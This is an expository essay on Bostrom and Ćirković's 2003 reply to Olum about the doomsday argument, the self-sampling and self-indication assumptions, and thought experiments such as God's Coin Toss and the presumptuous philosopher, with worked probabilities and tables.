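# Bostrom and Ćirković's reply to Olum on the doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption

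## The doomsday argument and the two assumptions

The doomsday argument is probabilistic reasoning about how long the human species will last. It starts from your place in the order of human births and concludes that early extinction is more probable than you would think from studying wars, plagues and asteroids alone. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived it in the early 1980s but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie put it into print in 1989. Most people who meet the argument suspect a mistake but disagree about where it lies. One proposal is that your existence is itself evidence that many people will live, and that this evidence exactly offsets the evidence from your place in the order. The physicist Ken Olum defended that proposal in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000). The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković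 rejected it in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), though they did not accept the doomsday argument either.

### From urns to birth ranks

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, introduced the reasoning with two urns. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. Without knowing which urn is which, you draw a ball at random from the left one and get number 7. The chance of drawing a 7 is one in ten from the ten-ball urn and one in a million from the other, so the draw favours the ten-ball urn by 100,000 to 1. If you began with even odds, you should be about 99.999% confident that the left urn holds ten balls.

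The rule at work is Bayes' rule. Take the credence you gave each hypothesis before the evidence came in (its prior probability) and multiply it by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. These are the posterior probabilities. For a hypothesis h and evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Carter and Leslie put people in the place of the balls. Your birth rank is your position in the order of all human births, and Olum puts it at roughly 60 billion. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two futures are possible. In the short one, S, the species dies out after a total of 200 billion people. In the long one, L, the total is 200 trillion. If you are equally likely to occupy any position in the sequence, your actual rank r had one chance in 200 billion of being yours under S and one chance in 200 trillion under L. The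 evidence is a thousand times more probable under S, and Bayes' rule gives

P(S | r) = P(S) / [P(S) + 0.001 × P(L)]

In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) assigns a prior of 5% to the short future. This figure is meant to represent whatever probability you reach from ordinary evidence about nuclear war, disease and other risks. The posterior is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 98%. The exact count of past births hardly matters. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives about 117 billion, nearly twice Olum's number, but a birth rank of 117 billion is still possible under both hypotheses and a thousand times more probable under S.

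The argument shifts probabilities but does not give a forecast by itself. Someone who starts with one chance in a thousand of a short future ends near even odds, and someone who starts with one in a million ends at about one in a thousand. Leslie stressed this, and took the argument as a reason for greater caution about the dangers. The argument also works with more than two hypotheses. Each one's prior is divided by the total population it implies, so smaller totals gain probability at the expense of larger ones. How much this changes your expectations depends on the prior. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, examined priors proportional to 1/N^s, where N is the total population, up to some enormous maximum. The argument turns a distant expected end into a near one only if s is between 1 and 2. If s is above 2, you should expect an early end even without the argument,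 and if s is below 1, you should not expect one even with it.

Your birth rank can be evidence for S over L because it is more probable under S. This answers a common first objection, that having a particular rank can prove nothing because every rank is improbable. The ratio of the two probabilities stays the same if you replace the exact rank with the coarser fact that you are among the first 200 billion people, which is certain under S and has one chance in a thousand under L. Bostrom's manuscript illustrates the point with an amnesia chamber, in which you have forgotten when you live. If you then learned that your rank was 300 billion, you could rule out S. Since a high rank would count against S, a low one has to count in its favour.

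Outside the chamber, you already knew your birth rank before you heard Carter's or Leslie's argument. Defenders of the argument reply that you had the evidence but had not drawn its consequences, and they ask what you would have believed without it. Bostrom thinks this kind of question sometimes has a clear answer, as it does when you have drawn a ball but not yet looked at it. For birth ranks, he could not describe a situation in which you don't know your rank, the rest of your evidence is unchanged, and a sceptic would have to accept the probabilities the argument needs, and he left the problem unresolved.

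### The self-sampling assumption

Bayes' rule is uncontroversial here. The claim that you had one chance in 200 billion, or in 200 trillion, of having your rank can be disputed, because no lottery assigned people to positions in history. Bostrom identified the premise behind those numbers and named it the self-sampling assumption (SSA): you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class.

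Bostrom and Ćirković describe the self-sampling assumption (SSA) as a rule for setting your conditional credence that you are a particular observer, given a full description of the world that leaves out who and when you are. If a tenth of the observers in your class are left-handed and you have no other clue to your own handedness, your credence that you are left-handed should be 10%. The rule doesn't require a physical process that randomly assigns souls to bodies. It still applies when you know a great deal else about yourself, just as a ball from an urn is still a random draw after you have read its number and weighed it. Further facts about you affect the calculation only if they bear on how many people there will be.

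The reference class is the set of observers of which you treat yourself as a random member, and its boundaries are unsettled. It cannot include oak trees, since you could not have been one. It also cannot be defined by reference to you. If it contained everyone born on your birthday or later, you would be certain to come early, so your early position would not be evidence of anything. The remaining candidates include all conscious beings, all self-aware beings, and only those who have thought about the doomsday argument. The choice affects the conclusion. Bostrom observed that if the class contains only people who have thought about the argument, an early position in it might mean only that later generations will lose interest in the subject.

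In the simple calculation above, humans are the only observers and all belong to the reference class. Bostrom and Ćirković provisionally include all observers in this class, but warn that the choice is "far from innocent". Their own solution to the doomsday argument depends on relaxing that assumption.

### The self-indication assumption and the cancellation

Olum accepts SSA but avoids the doomsday conclusion by adding a second principle, the self-indication assumption (SIA). It says that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply, other things equal. The usual intuition is that a more populous world has more slots into which you could have been born, so your existence is less surprising there. The boost is supposed to come from your existence alone. Astronomical discoveries that make a large population likely are separate evidence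 and belong in the prior.

Applied to the example, SIA comes first and the birth rank second.

| Step | Short future (200 billion) | Long future (200 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 95% |
| Prior × number of people | 10 billion | 190 trillion |
| Credence after SIA | about 0.005% | about 99.995% |
| Chance of your birth rank | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Second row × fourth row | 0.05 | 0.95 |
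| Final credence | 5% | 95% |

After the first step you are almost certain of the long future, with odds of 19,000 to 1 in its favour. Your birth rank then favours the short future by a thousand to one, exactly as in the doomsday argument, so the odds for the long future return to 19 to 1. The probability of the short future is again 5%, the figure you had from studying ordinary risks.

The numbers play no special part in this. Write P(N) for the prior credence that N people will ever live, and r for your birth rank. SIA and SSA contribute one line each:

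P(N | you exist) ∝ N × P(N)

P(r | N, you exist) = 1/N if N is at least r, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying them, for every N that is at least r, gives

P(N | r) ∝ (1/N) × N × P(N) = P(N)

The factors N and 1/N cancel for any prior. Your birth rank still rules out totals smaller than itself, and the remaining hypotheses keep their relative probabilities.

Kopf and colleagues explain the result with two roads, a short one with few houses and a long one with many. A house picked at random from all the houses is probably on the long road. If you then learn that it is the seventh from the north end, the odds between the roads return to even, because each road has exactly one seventh house. Similarly, a short human history and a long one each contain exactly one person with your birth rank.

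The boost cancels the doomsday shift only if it is strictly proportional to the number of observers. A vaguer principle, on which existence gives you *some* reason to expect many observers, would leave part of the shift in place. If the boost grew only with the square root of the population, for instance, the probability of the short future in the example would be about 62%. The cancellation also requires that you know your birth rank. If you don't know your rank among all the observers included in the rival hypotheses, nothing offsets the boost. Bostrom's best-known objection, about a presumptuous philosopher who settles a question in physics by counting observers, relies on this.

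The 5% could be the credence that human history will be short, estimated from the dangers without reference to you, or the credence that you, an existing observer, are living in a short history. On the first reading, SIA converts the 5% into the second credence, and updating on your birth rank brings it back to 5%. A defender of the doomsday argument holds that your existence doesn't change the credence, provided that each history contains some observers, and so applies the birth rank directly to the 5%. Kopf and colleagues thought the first reading more natural, because a theory of how histories unfold would supply that probability. They claimed only that the doomsday argument is unnecessary if you start from that reading, not that they had proved it wrong.

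The labels can mislead readers who know them from later discussions. LessWrong's reference page *Self-Indication Assumption* uses "SIA" for what Bostrom would call SSA and SIA together, which makes the two look like alternatives. In the 2002–2003 exchange they are separate premises, and Olum accepts both. Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA and hold that SSA gives the right probabilities only in special cases. The simple doomsday argument needs SSA without SIA, a combination that neither side defends as a general rule.

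### How the exchange came about

Dennis Dieks first used the idea against the doomsday argument in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 1992, without stating it as a separate principle. Leslie discussed the same objection that year and was unpersuaded; he thought it wrong to treat people as if they had once been immaterial souls hoping for a body. Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact. Bostrom's 1996 manuscript gave the principle a name, the "Self-Indication Axiom", and came down against it. Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour*, reached the cancellation independently: your existing at all favours a later doom, your existing now favours a sooner one, and in simple cases the two effects balance. Olum posted his paper in October 2000, and the *Philosophical Quarterly* published it in 2002, the year in which Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* set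 out the case against SIA at length. Bostrom and Ćirković's reply followed in the same journal in 2003. (The physicist Richard Gott's 1993 argument, which predicts how long a thing will last from how long it has lasted already, often goes by the same name but is a different argument, and the reply sets it aside.)

Dieks, Kopf and colleagues, and Bartha and Hitchcock had mostly just pointed out that SIA cancels the doomsday argument, which is a weak reason to believe SIA. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (2002) complained that this cancellation may be the best argument for SIA, and that adopting SIA for that reason alone begs the question against the doomsday argument. Olum gave reasons for SIA that don't depend on disliking the doomsday conclusion, chiefly that merely possible observers should be treated the same way as actual ones. He also addressed Leslie's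 and Bostrom's objections, and Bostrom and Ćirković credit him with advancing the debate by doing so.

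## Olum's case for treating possible observers like actual ones

### God's Coin Toss

Olum argues for SIA on its own merits with a thought experiment in which, unlike in human history, the sizes of the rival populations are known. In the version in Bostrom's thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), God tosses a coin to decide whether to create one man or two. In Olum's version, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person sits alone in a numbered room, 1 to 10 or 1 to 1,000, and cannot see or talk to the others. You know all of this, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

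On the analysis that Olum attributes to Leslie and Bostrom, which uses SSA without SIA, your credence in heads is 1/2 before you look at the number, because the coin is fair. Heads would certainly put you in one of the first ten rooms, and tails would do so with probability 1/100. Bayes' rule then gives

P(heads | room 1–10) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99

With SIA, your credence in heads starts at 10/1,010, or about 0.01, before you look at your room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. (Olum's preprint has "heads" here where it should have "tails", which gets 0.99.) The low room number then favours heads by a hundred to one, which brings your credence back to 1/2. Olum also reaches 1/2 by counting the ways you could be in one of the first ten rooms. There are ten if the coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails.

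Everyone in the dispute agrees about what to think if God skips the toss and creates both groups. There are then 1,010 people, so you are probably in the large group until you see your number. If the number is low, you are equally likely to be in either group. Olum proposes that you should reason the same way when the toss decides which group God creates. SIA follows if you treat the two possible groups as you would treat two groups that both exist.

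### Random selection or a guaranteed place

Olum illustrates the issue with two experiments about which he expects no disagreement. In both, you are one of a very large pool of volunteers, each in a separate waiting room, and the experimenter explains the procedure before she tosses a coin.

In the first protocol, the experimenter draws volunteers at random from the pool, ten if the coin lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. With a pool of a million, your chance of being picked is one in 100,000 on heads and one in 1,000 on tails. Finding yourself in a numbered room is therefore strong evidence for tails, and your credence in heads goes from 0.01 to 0.5, as it does with SIA. In the second protocol, the experimenter guarantees you a place, taking you and nine others on heads or you and 999 others on tails, and assigns the rooms at random. Because you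 knew you would take part, doing so gives you no evidence about the coin, and your credence in heads goes from 0.5 to 0.99.

Olum thinks God's Coin Toss resembles the first protocol because everyone in it has the same information, which is impossible in the second protocol. The heads group has only ten places, so at most nine other people can have had your guarantee, and on tails at least 990 participants must have started out knowing something different. To apply the second protocol to creation, you would have to suppose that God was bound to create you however the coin fell, and that most of the other people on tails had no such guarantee. The fact that you exist doesn't justify this assumption, because a volunteer in the first protocol was also in fact picked, and she is still right to count that as evidence for tails.

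Bostrom rejects the comparison with a random draw. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, he holds that you are a sample from the observers who actually exist, not from all possible observers. He grants that SIA would be right if a messenger had picked a possible observer at random, checked whether that observer existed, and reported the answer. The messenger could have found that the observer didn't exist, but you could not have learned that about yourself. In Olum's example, by contrast, the volunteers who weren't picked are still in their waiting rooms and can notice that nobody came for them.

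This difference is real, and it weakens the argument from symmetry. A defender of SSA doesn't need the second protocol. Everyone in God's Coin Toss can start with a credence of 1/2, and everyone with a low room number can move to 0.99, without anyone having a guaranteed place. Olum has shown that no even-handed selection from a pool produces the doomsday figures, but this settles the matter only for someone who already thinks that coming into existence is like being selected.

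### From ten people to none, and from people to chimpanzees

Some of Olum's other arguments avoid this difficulty, because they look at what happens to the credences when the details of the toss change.

Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces a known number N. If N is zero, your existence proves that the coin landed tails. With SIA, your credence in heads before you learn your room number is N/(N + 10 billion), which falls smoothly to zero as N does. Without SIA, it stays at 1/2 as N falls from ten billion to one, then drops to zero when N does. Olum finds this jump strange. Bostrom is committed to it because he holds that your existence counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis makes it unlikely that any observers of your kind would exist, and a single observer is enough. The jump looks less arbitrary if you vary the chance of there being anyone.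 If heads produced one person with probability q and otherwise nobody, Bostrom's rule would give heads a credence of q/(1 + q), which goes smoothly to zero as q does. So someone who rejects SIA can accept the discontinuity, though it is odd.

In the next case, heads produces ten humans, and tails produces the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees in the remaining rooms. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, SSA alone makes you 99% confident of heads, as before. If they don't, you were bound to be in one of the first ten rooms, and your credence stays at 1/2. Olum objects that you shouldn't have to settle how intelligent chimpanzees are to judge the coin, since you already know you aren't one.

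Bostrom accepts that the answer depends on what is in the other rooms. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (2002), he takes the version with one or two people and replaces the second person with a rock. Your credence that the second room is filled is 1/3 if it would hold a person and 1/2 if it would hold a rock, even though you know you are in the first room. Rocks are clearly outside the reference class. He leaves open at that stage whether a gifted chimpanzee or a Neanderthal is inside it, and says thought experiments can usually avoid the problem by stipulating that there are no borderline cases.

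With SIA the boundary makes no difference, and a line of algebra explains why. Write n for the number of observers in the reference class if a hypothesis h is true, and k for the number of them who have all the evidence you have. Then

P(h | your evidence) ∝ P(h) × n × (k/n) = P(h) × k

Under SIA, the size of the reference class doesn't affect your credence in heads. Adding chimpanzees to the class raises n but leaves k at ten, so your credence is 1/2 whether or not you include them. This is a considerable advantage for SIA, since the reference class is the least settled part of SSA, and it doesn't depend on imagining souls waiting to be picked.

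### Betting on repeated tosses

Suppose God tosses the coin a thousand times and creates a separate group after each toss. About 500 tosses land heads and 500 tails. The heads groups then hold 5,000 people and the tails groups 500,000, but each kind has 5,000 people in rooms 1 to 10. If people in those rooms pay 99 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads, they win half the time and so lose an average of 49 cents a ticket.

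SSA gives the right odds here even without SIA, because the mixture of large and small groups is almost certain in advance. Bostrom makes the same calculation for a universe known to contain a million small civilisations and a million large ones. The doomsday shift disappears, and we keep the ordinary estimate of our prospects. The dispute is therefore about cases with only one toss or one civilisation. Leslie accepted that a single case is different, and that the bets that would win most over endless repetitions are then no guide to probability. Olum replies that a method for computing probabilities has gone wrong if its odds are far from the ones a bettor should use.

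The shift from the single case to the repeated one is gradual. If SSA applies to everyone created in all the tosses, your credence that your own toss landed heads, given a low room number, is 0.99 with one toss, 0.97 with two and 0.58 with ten. It therefore depends on how often God tossed the coin for other people, whom you may never be able to meet. Olum similarly objects that the strength of the doomsday argument depends on whether there are civilisations in regions of the universe that can never affect ours. Bostrom replies that no influence has to travel from those regions. Your beliefs about distant places regularly bear on your beliefs about nearby ones, or you could never learn about distant places by studying nearby ones. This answers any worry about causation, but it doesn't explain why these particular distant facts should be relevant to a fair coin. Olum's view is simpler on this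 point, since under SIA your credence is 1/2 for any number of tosses.

### The supernova

Olum also argues that SSA without SIA implies that people have powers they can't have. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. Humanity makes a binding plan to found space colonies if the star explodes, and not otherwise, so that an explosion would lead to a thousand times as many people. An explosion would then make your early place in history a thousand times less probable. By the doomsday reasoning, your credence in the explosion should fall from 90% to 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.1), or about 0.9%. The same reasoning applies if the light is already on its way and the star exploded, or didn't, years before anyone made the plan. Humanity would then seem to have protected itself from a past event by planning to have more descendants.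 With SIA, your credence in the explosion stays at 90%.

Olum tries to reproduce the effect in the laboratory. The experimenter fills rooms 1 to 10 at random, and the person in room 10 tosses a coin and calls it. If the call is wrong, the experimenter fills the other 990 rooms. You learn nothing about the call from being in a low-numbered room. For your room number to be informative, the experimenter has to know in advance whether the call will be right. She then puts you in one of the first ten rooms if it will be, and in any of the thousand if it won't. A low number now suggests a correct call, but only because she has used her foreknowledge to give you a hint, and she can't give everybody the same hint.

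Bostrom had discussed similar cases, including several with Adam and Eve and one in which a world government tries to prevent gamma-ray bursts. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, he argues that the plan would be a sign of the good outcome but not its cause, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. People who never carry out such a plan can consistently believe that it wouldn't have worked. Olum thought it easier to give up the reasoning that leads to such strained arguments.

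Ćirković answered Olum on this point in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* (2001), before the joint reply. He says there is no reason to rule out backward causation in advance, provided that it doesn't lead to a "bilking" paradox. In such a paradox, a later event causes an earlier one that then prevents the later event, as when a time traveller kills an ancestor. The supernova plan contains no such loop, because the star's failure to explode doesn't prevent anyone from having made the plan. Ćirković adds that Olum conflates two kinds of probability. The physical chance of an asteroid impact doesn't depend on how it would affect us, whereas the doomsday argument changes our credence, which reflects our ignorance and can respond to other evidence.

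Both points are correct, and they show that SSA isn't inconsistent. They don't make it reasonable to be 99% confident that the star won't explode, which was what Olum found ridiculous. The distinction between chance and credence doesn't help much either, because someone who knows the physical chance of an event should normally adopt it as their credence. In Bostrom's own example, Quantum Joe is alone in the universe and builds a device with a one-in-ten chance of displaying a zero. If it displays any other digit, it will create ten thousand clones of him. SSA makes Joe about 99.9% confident of a zero. Bostrom argues that Joe may depart from the known chance because he has extra evidence, his early position among observers. He still calls the result "deeply counterintuitive" and treats it as a reason to look for a theory more general than SSA.

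By the time of the joint reply, both sides agreed that SSA gives bad advice in such cases if the reference class includes all observers. Ćirković had already said that these cases support SIA only if there is no other way to repair SSA, and he and Bostrom think there is one.

### A test of quantum mechanics

Olum's last argument concerns quantum theory, which assigns weights to the possible outcomes of a process. Single-history interpretations, such as the Copenhagen one, treat the weights as probabilities and hold that only one outcome occurs. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality. If God's coin is a quantum device, many-worlds implies that both groups of people exist, and defenders of the doomsday argument agree that it then has no force. Olum finds it strange that the likelihood of a disaster should depend on which interpretation is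 correct, since the interpretations are supposed to describe the same physical processes. The same problem arises in quantum cosmology, where a theory of the whole universe yields an enormous range of outcomes with different numbers of observers. Without SIA, such a theory's predictions about what we should see depend on the interpretation, which Olum counts against rejecting SIA.

Bostrom and Ćirković accept that the predictions differ but deny that this is a fault. They think it would be interesting if observation could distinguish between two such different conceptions of the world. They credit the idea to the physicist Don Page, one of those who had shown that SIA cancels the doomsday shift. In *Can Quantum Cosmology Give Observational Consequences of Many-Worlds Quantum Theory?*, Page explains the difference with lottery tickets. In a single-history theory, each world holds tickets in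 proportion to its weight, and the draw decides which world exists. In a many-worlds theory, each observer holds tickets in proportion to the weight of their world, so a populous world has more tickets in total.

Bostrom and Ćirković give a model with two worlds.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum weight | 1 − 10^-30 | 10^-30 |
| Observers | 10^10 | 10^50 |
| Weight × observers | about 10^10 | 10^20 |

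In a single-history theory without SIA, the probability that we find ourselves in World B is just its weight, 10^-30. In a many-worlds theory both worlds exist, and SSA applies to the observers in both, each counted according to the weight of their world:

P(World B) = 10^20 / (10^20 + 10^10) ≈ 1 − 10^-10

Discovering that we live in World B would therefore favour many-worlds by about 10^30 to 1, while discovering that we live in World A would favour a single history by about 10^10 to 1. In Page's original model, most observers in one world see the universe contract and most in the other see it expand, so the expansion of our own universe could in principle serve as the test. Nobody can yet run this test, because it needs an accepted cosmological theory to supply the weights. Page called its application to one existing proposal "highly speculative".

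Adding SIA removes the difference. In the single-history theory, you multiply each world's probability by its number of observers, which gives 10^10 for World A and 10^20 for World B. These are the same as the many-worlds figures, so the probability of World B is again 1 − 10^-10, and finding ourselves there favours neither interpretation. Olum regards this as the sensible result.

Which side has the stronger argument depends partly on whether many-worlds is an interpretation of quantum mechanics or a rival theory. Ćirković had argued in 2001 that it was increasingly regarded as a separate theory, and rival theories may well predict different things. But in the same paper he praised Bostrom's approach for not depending on the version of quantum mechanics, which is hard to reconcile with the later enthusiasm for a test. Olum's objection about disasters is harder to turn into an advantage.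 If a quantum event will decide whether humanity survives, SSA alone raises the probability of extinction under one interpretation but not the other, before anyone has made an observation that could distinguish them.

Olum's neutrality also depends on weighting the observers in each branch by that branch's quantum weight. Ćirković claimed that SIA supports many-worlds because many-worlds contains so many more observers, and this is right if every observer in every branch counts equally. The many-worlds version of the model would then have about 10^50 observers, against an expected 10^20 in the single-history version, so SIA would favour the many-worlds version by 10^30 to 1 before we had checked which world we were in.

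## Bostrom and Ćirković's case against self-indication

The main objection to SIA concerns cases where nothing offsets its boost to the larger group, as a low room number does in God's Coin Toss. Bostrom describes a simple one in *Anthropic Bias*. A wheel of fortune has one chance in a thousand of creating a million people, and otherwise creates one person. You know that you exist and how the wheel works, but nothing about how it landed. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its number of people gives 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 for the million people and 0.999 for the single person. Under SIA, you should therefore be 99.9% sure that the wheel created a million people. Bostrom thinks this is wrong, because everything you can observe is consistent with your being the only person there.

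### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known version of the objection is about physics. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. According to T1, the universe is finite and contains a trillion trillion observers (10^24). According to T2, it is much larger and contains a trillion trillion trillion (10^36). Theoretical considerations favour neither, and the physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will rule one of them out. A philosopher who believes in SIA tells them not to bother. If the priors are equal, then

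P(T2 | we exist) / P(T1 | we exist) = 10^36 / 10^24 = 10^12

and T2 is already a trillion times more probable than T1.

Knowing your human birth rank doesn't change these odds, because if T2 is true, about a trillion times as many planets have somebody with a history and a birth rank like yours. According to *Anthropic Bias*, when you don't know your rank among all the observers in the cosmos, an early place in your own species still suggests that a large share of species die young, which is bad news for yours, but it gives you no information about how many species there are. We may well be in the philosopher's position, since we don't know how many intelligent beings live elsewhere or came before us.

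Bostrom and Ćirković regard the case as "something close to a reductio" of SIA.

### Olum's answer

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories are about equally probable before counting observers. Suppose physicists agreed on a single theory in which many universes exist, some a trillion times larger than others. Nearly all observers would live in the large ones, and you should assume you do too. Olum thinks you should reason the same way when the large and small universes belong to rival theories, just as with the two possible groups in God's Coin Toss.

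But he also doubts that the theories should start out equal. He imagines a crank who believes that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes". Every reputable scientist thinks the theory is garbage, but the chance that they are all wrong is surely greater than one in 10^(10^100). With SIA, the crank could then argue that his theory is probably true. The only way to avoid that conclusion is to give the theory a prior smaller than one in 10^(10^100).

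Olum argues that we already reason like this about money. A stranger asks you for a dollar and promises to give you ten tomorrow. If you are trying to maximise your expected winnings and you refuse, you must think the chance that he will pay is below 10%. It would be odd to put it below one in a million, because people who make such offers are sometimes honest. Yet you would still refuse if he promised ten million dollars, so you must think the chance of that payment is below one in ten million. If you would refuse any sum he promised, your credence that he will pay has to fall at least as fast as the sum rises. Olum suggests that, by analogy, a theory may be improbable in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes.

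Bostrom and Ćirković call this the OLUM-prior. It favors T1 by a trillion to one, because T1's universe is a trillion times smaller. SIA then multiplies the odds for T2 by a trillion, which makes the two theories equally likely, so the physicists should run their experiment after all.

Bostrom and Ćirković rightly call the analogy "tenuous". You distrust the stranger more as the sum rises because a liar can name a large sum as easily as a small one, and because few people can hand out ten million dollars. Neither reason applies to a physical theory whose equations imply a large universe. The crank is a closer comparison, since he can make up any number, but nobody made up the sizes in T1 and T2 to win an argument.

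### Is a smaller universe more probable?

Bostrom and Ćirković look for another justification for the OLUM-prior. The doomsday argument can't provide one, because nobody in the story knows their cosmic birth rank. The best candidate is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories are better. But they reply that simplicity in science means few independent assumptions, few adjustable parameters and no special clauses to explain away awkward results, not few electrons. Physicists don't generally object to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics for containing too much stuff.

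Bostrom and Ćirković also appeal to the practice of cosmologists, who show no reluctance to propose very large worlds. Cosmologists all agree that the cosmos is enormous, and most of them, according to the reply, probably think it is infinite and that our universe is one of a vast number. This practice is evidence against the OLUM-prior only if cosmologists aren't also relying on SIA. Someone who held both would show no reluctance either, because the two adjustments cancel and leave theories to be judged on their merits.

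Finally, the thought experiment stipulates that T1 and T2 have about the same prior probability, and the symmetry considerations are meant to make this plausible. Whatever is true of actual cosmology, a defender of SIA has to say what the philosopher should believe in this case, unless they think the case is incoherent. Olum says that the philosopher is right. The OLUM-prior may spare him from having to say the same about real theories, but it doesn't help him in the thought experiment.

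### Presumptuous Philosopher II

Bostrom and Ćirković then construct a case in which the OLUM-prior makes no difference even if it is correct. SIA raises the probability of theories with more observers, while the OLUM-prior lowers the probability of theories with a larger universe. In the original story, the theory with more observers also had the larger universe, because both theories had the same density of observers.

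The sequel is set in 2200, when the physicists have replaced the old theories with T3 and T4. They agree about the size of the cosmos and are equally simple and well supported, but observers are a trillion times more densely distributed in T4. Nobody can check this by looking, because civilisations are so sparse in both theories that we would almost certainly have none within sight. Both theories make it virtually certain that the cosmos contains many quintillions of civilisations, so neither made it unlikely that observers would exist. The philosopher announces that the probability of T3 is one in a trillion and that a planned experiment is unnecessary.

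The physicists offer to pay him $1,000 if the experiment favours T4, provided he pays them $10,000 if it favours T3. He gladly accepts the bet, and loses. The experiment gives a misleading result one time in a million, so the physicists propose to repeat it, and he accepts the same bet again. The reply ends the story there, with him "making a fool of himself". If the tests err independently and keep favouring T3, we can work out when he changes his mind.

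| Tests favouring T3 | Physicists' odds | Philosopher's odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | even | 10^12 to 1 for T4 |
| One | 10^6 to 1 for T3 | 10^6 to 1 for T4 |
| Two | 10^12 to 1 for T3 | even |
| Three | 10^18 to 1 for T3 | 10^6 to 1 for T3 |

Each result multiplies the odds for T3 by about a million. After the first, the philosopher still thinks equipment failure is much more likely. After the second, he has lost $20,000 and is undecided, so he would turn down a third bet on those terms. The third result convinces him of T3.

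The presumptuous philosopher does respond to evidence by the ordinary rules, but he looks foolish because he needs so much of it before he will believe an experiment that convinced everybody else at once. The bets add little to the objection, because the story stipulates that he loses them. If his starting odds were right, two such results in a row would be extraordinarily bad luck, which can happen to a sensible gambler. Someone who thinks that existence is evidence for T4 will therefore not be moved by the lost money. But the case does rule out Olum's way of avoiding the objection, because the two universes are the same size and a penalty on size leaves the odds at a trillion to one.

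### The OLUM*-prior

A defender of SIA could instead penalise theories for their number of observers, using what Bostrom and Ćirković call the OLUM*-prior. This prior would favour T3 by a trillion to one, SIA would offset that advantage, and the theories would again be equally probable. Bostrom and Ćirković concede that this would fix the problem, but they think the new prior is as unjustified as the OLUM-prior. Their more serious objection is that it cancels SIA and so returns us to "square one".

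The cancellation follows from the definitions. Let Q(h) be the credence a hypothesis deserves on its ordinary merits, and N the number of observers it implies. Suppose, as in the simple doomsday argument, that humans are the only observers and you know your birth rank. The penalty, SIA and the birth rank then contribute one factor each:

P(h | birth rank) ∝ [Q(h) / N] × N × (1/N) = Q(h) / N

This is the formula for the doomsday argument. In the example with 200 billion or 200 trillion people, the penalty raises the probability of the short future from 5% to about 98%, SIA lowers it back to 5%, and your birth rank raises it to about 98% again. The penalty is equally strange in God's Coin Toss, where, before taking your existence into account, you would have to think a fair coin had a 99% chance of landing heads merely because tails would create more people.

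The original OLUM-prior doesn't have this defect. A short human history and a long one can take place in a universe of the same size, so a penalty on size doesn't change their probabilities, and SIA can still cancel the doomsday shift. But for the same reason, the prior can't help with T3 and T4. A penalty that handles both cases would have to penalize a theory for observers on distant planets but not for observers in future centuries. It is hard to think of a reason for that distinction except that it gives the desired answers.

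### Sampling moments instead of people

Bostrom and Ćirković deny that SIA is the only alternative to the doomsday argument. If it were, one might tolerate the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. They refer to the theory Bostrom developed in *Anthropic Bias*, which starts from the observation that you can be ignorant of what time it is as well as of who you are. The sampling is therefore over observer-moments, which are short stretches of one observer's experience. Under the theory's basic rule, the strong self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

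In one thought experiment, a man with severe amnesia is the only observer ever to exist. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and can't remember how long he has been anywhere. At any point, his credence that he is in Room 1 should be 2/3. Sampling whole people wouldn't help him, because he is the only observer. Observer-moments can be any length, provided they are all the same length and short enough for the problem.

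Suppose a hypothesis h implies that there are n observer-moments in your reference class, and that k of them have exactly your evidence. In simple cases, Bostrom's general formula reduces to

P(h | your evidence) ∝ P(h) × k/n

SIA in effect removes the n, as the chimpanzee case showed. Bostrom keeps the n but lets the reference class depend on what you know at the time. You needn't put yourself in the same class as people whose information is relevantly different, or even as yourself an hour ago.

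In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom applies this method to a coin toss that creates one or two people, whose beards differ in colour. The method also works for God's Coin Toss. Suppose everyone spends an hour in the dark, then an hour with the light on and the room number visible, and each hour counts as one observer-moment. Heads produces 20 observer-moments and tails 2,000, and in either case ten belong to people who know they are in one of the first ten rooms. If all observer-moments are in one class, those ten make up 10/20 of it after heads and 10/2,000 after tails. Someone who sees a low number should therefore have a credence in heads of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 0.99, as in the doomsday argument.

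If the class includes only people who know that they are in the first ten rooms, everyone in it has the same evidence about the coin, whichever way it landed. The ratio is 10/10 for both heads and tails, so the credence in heads stays at 0.5. People who don't yet know whether they are in the first ten rooms form a separate class, and their credence should also be 0.5.

| Credence in heads | In the dark | After seeing a low number |
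|---|---|---|
| SSA with one class for everyone | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| SSA with SIA | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Observer-moments with separate classes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

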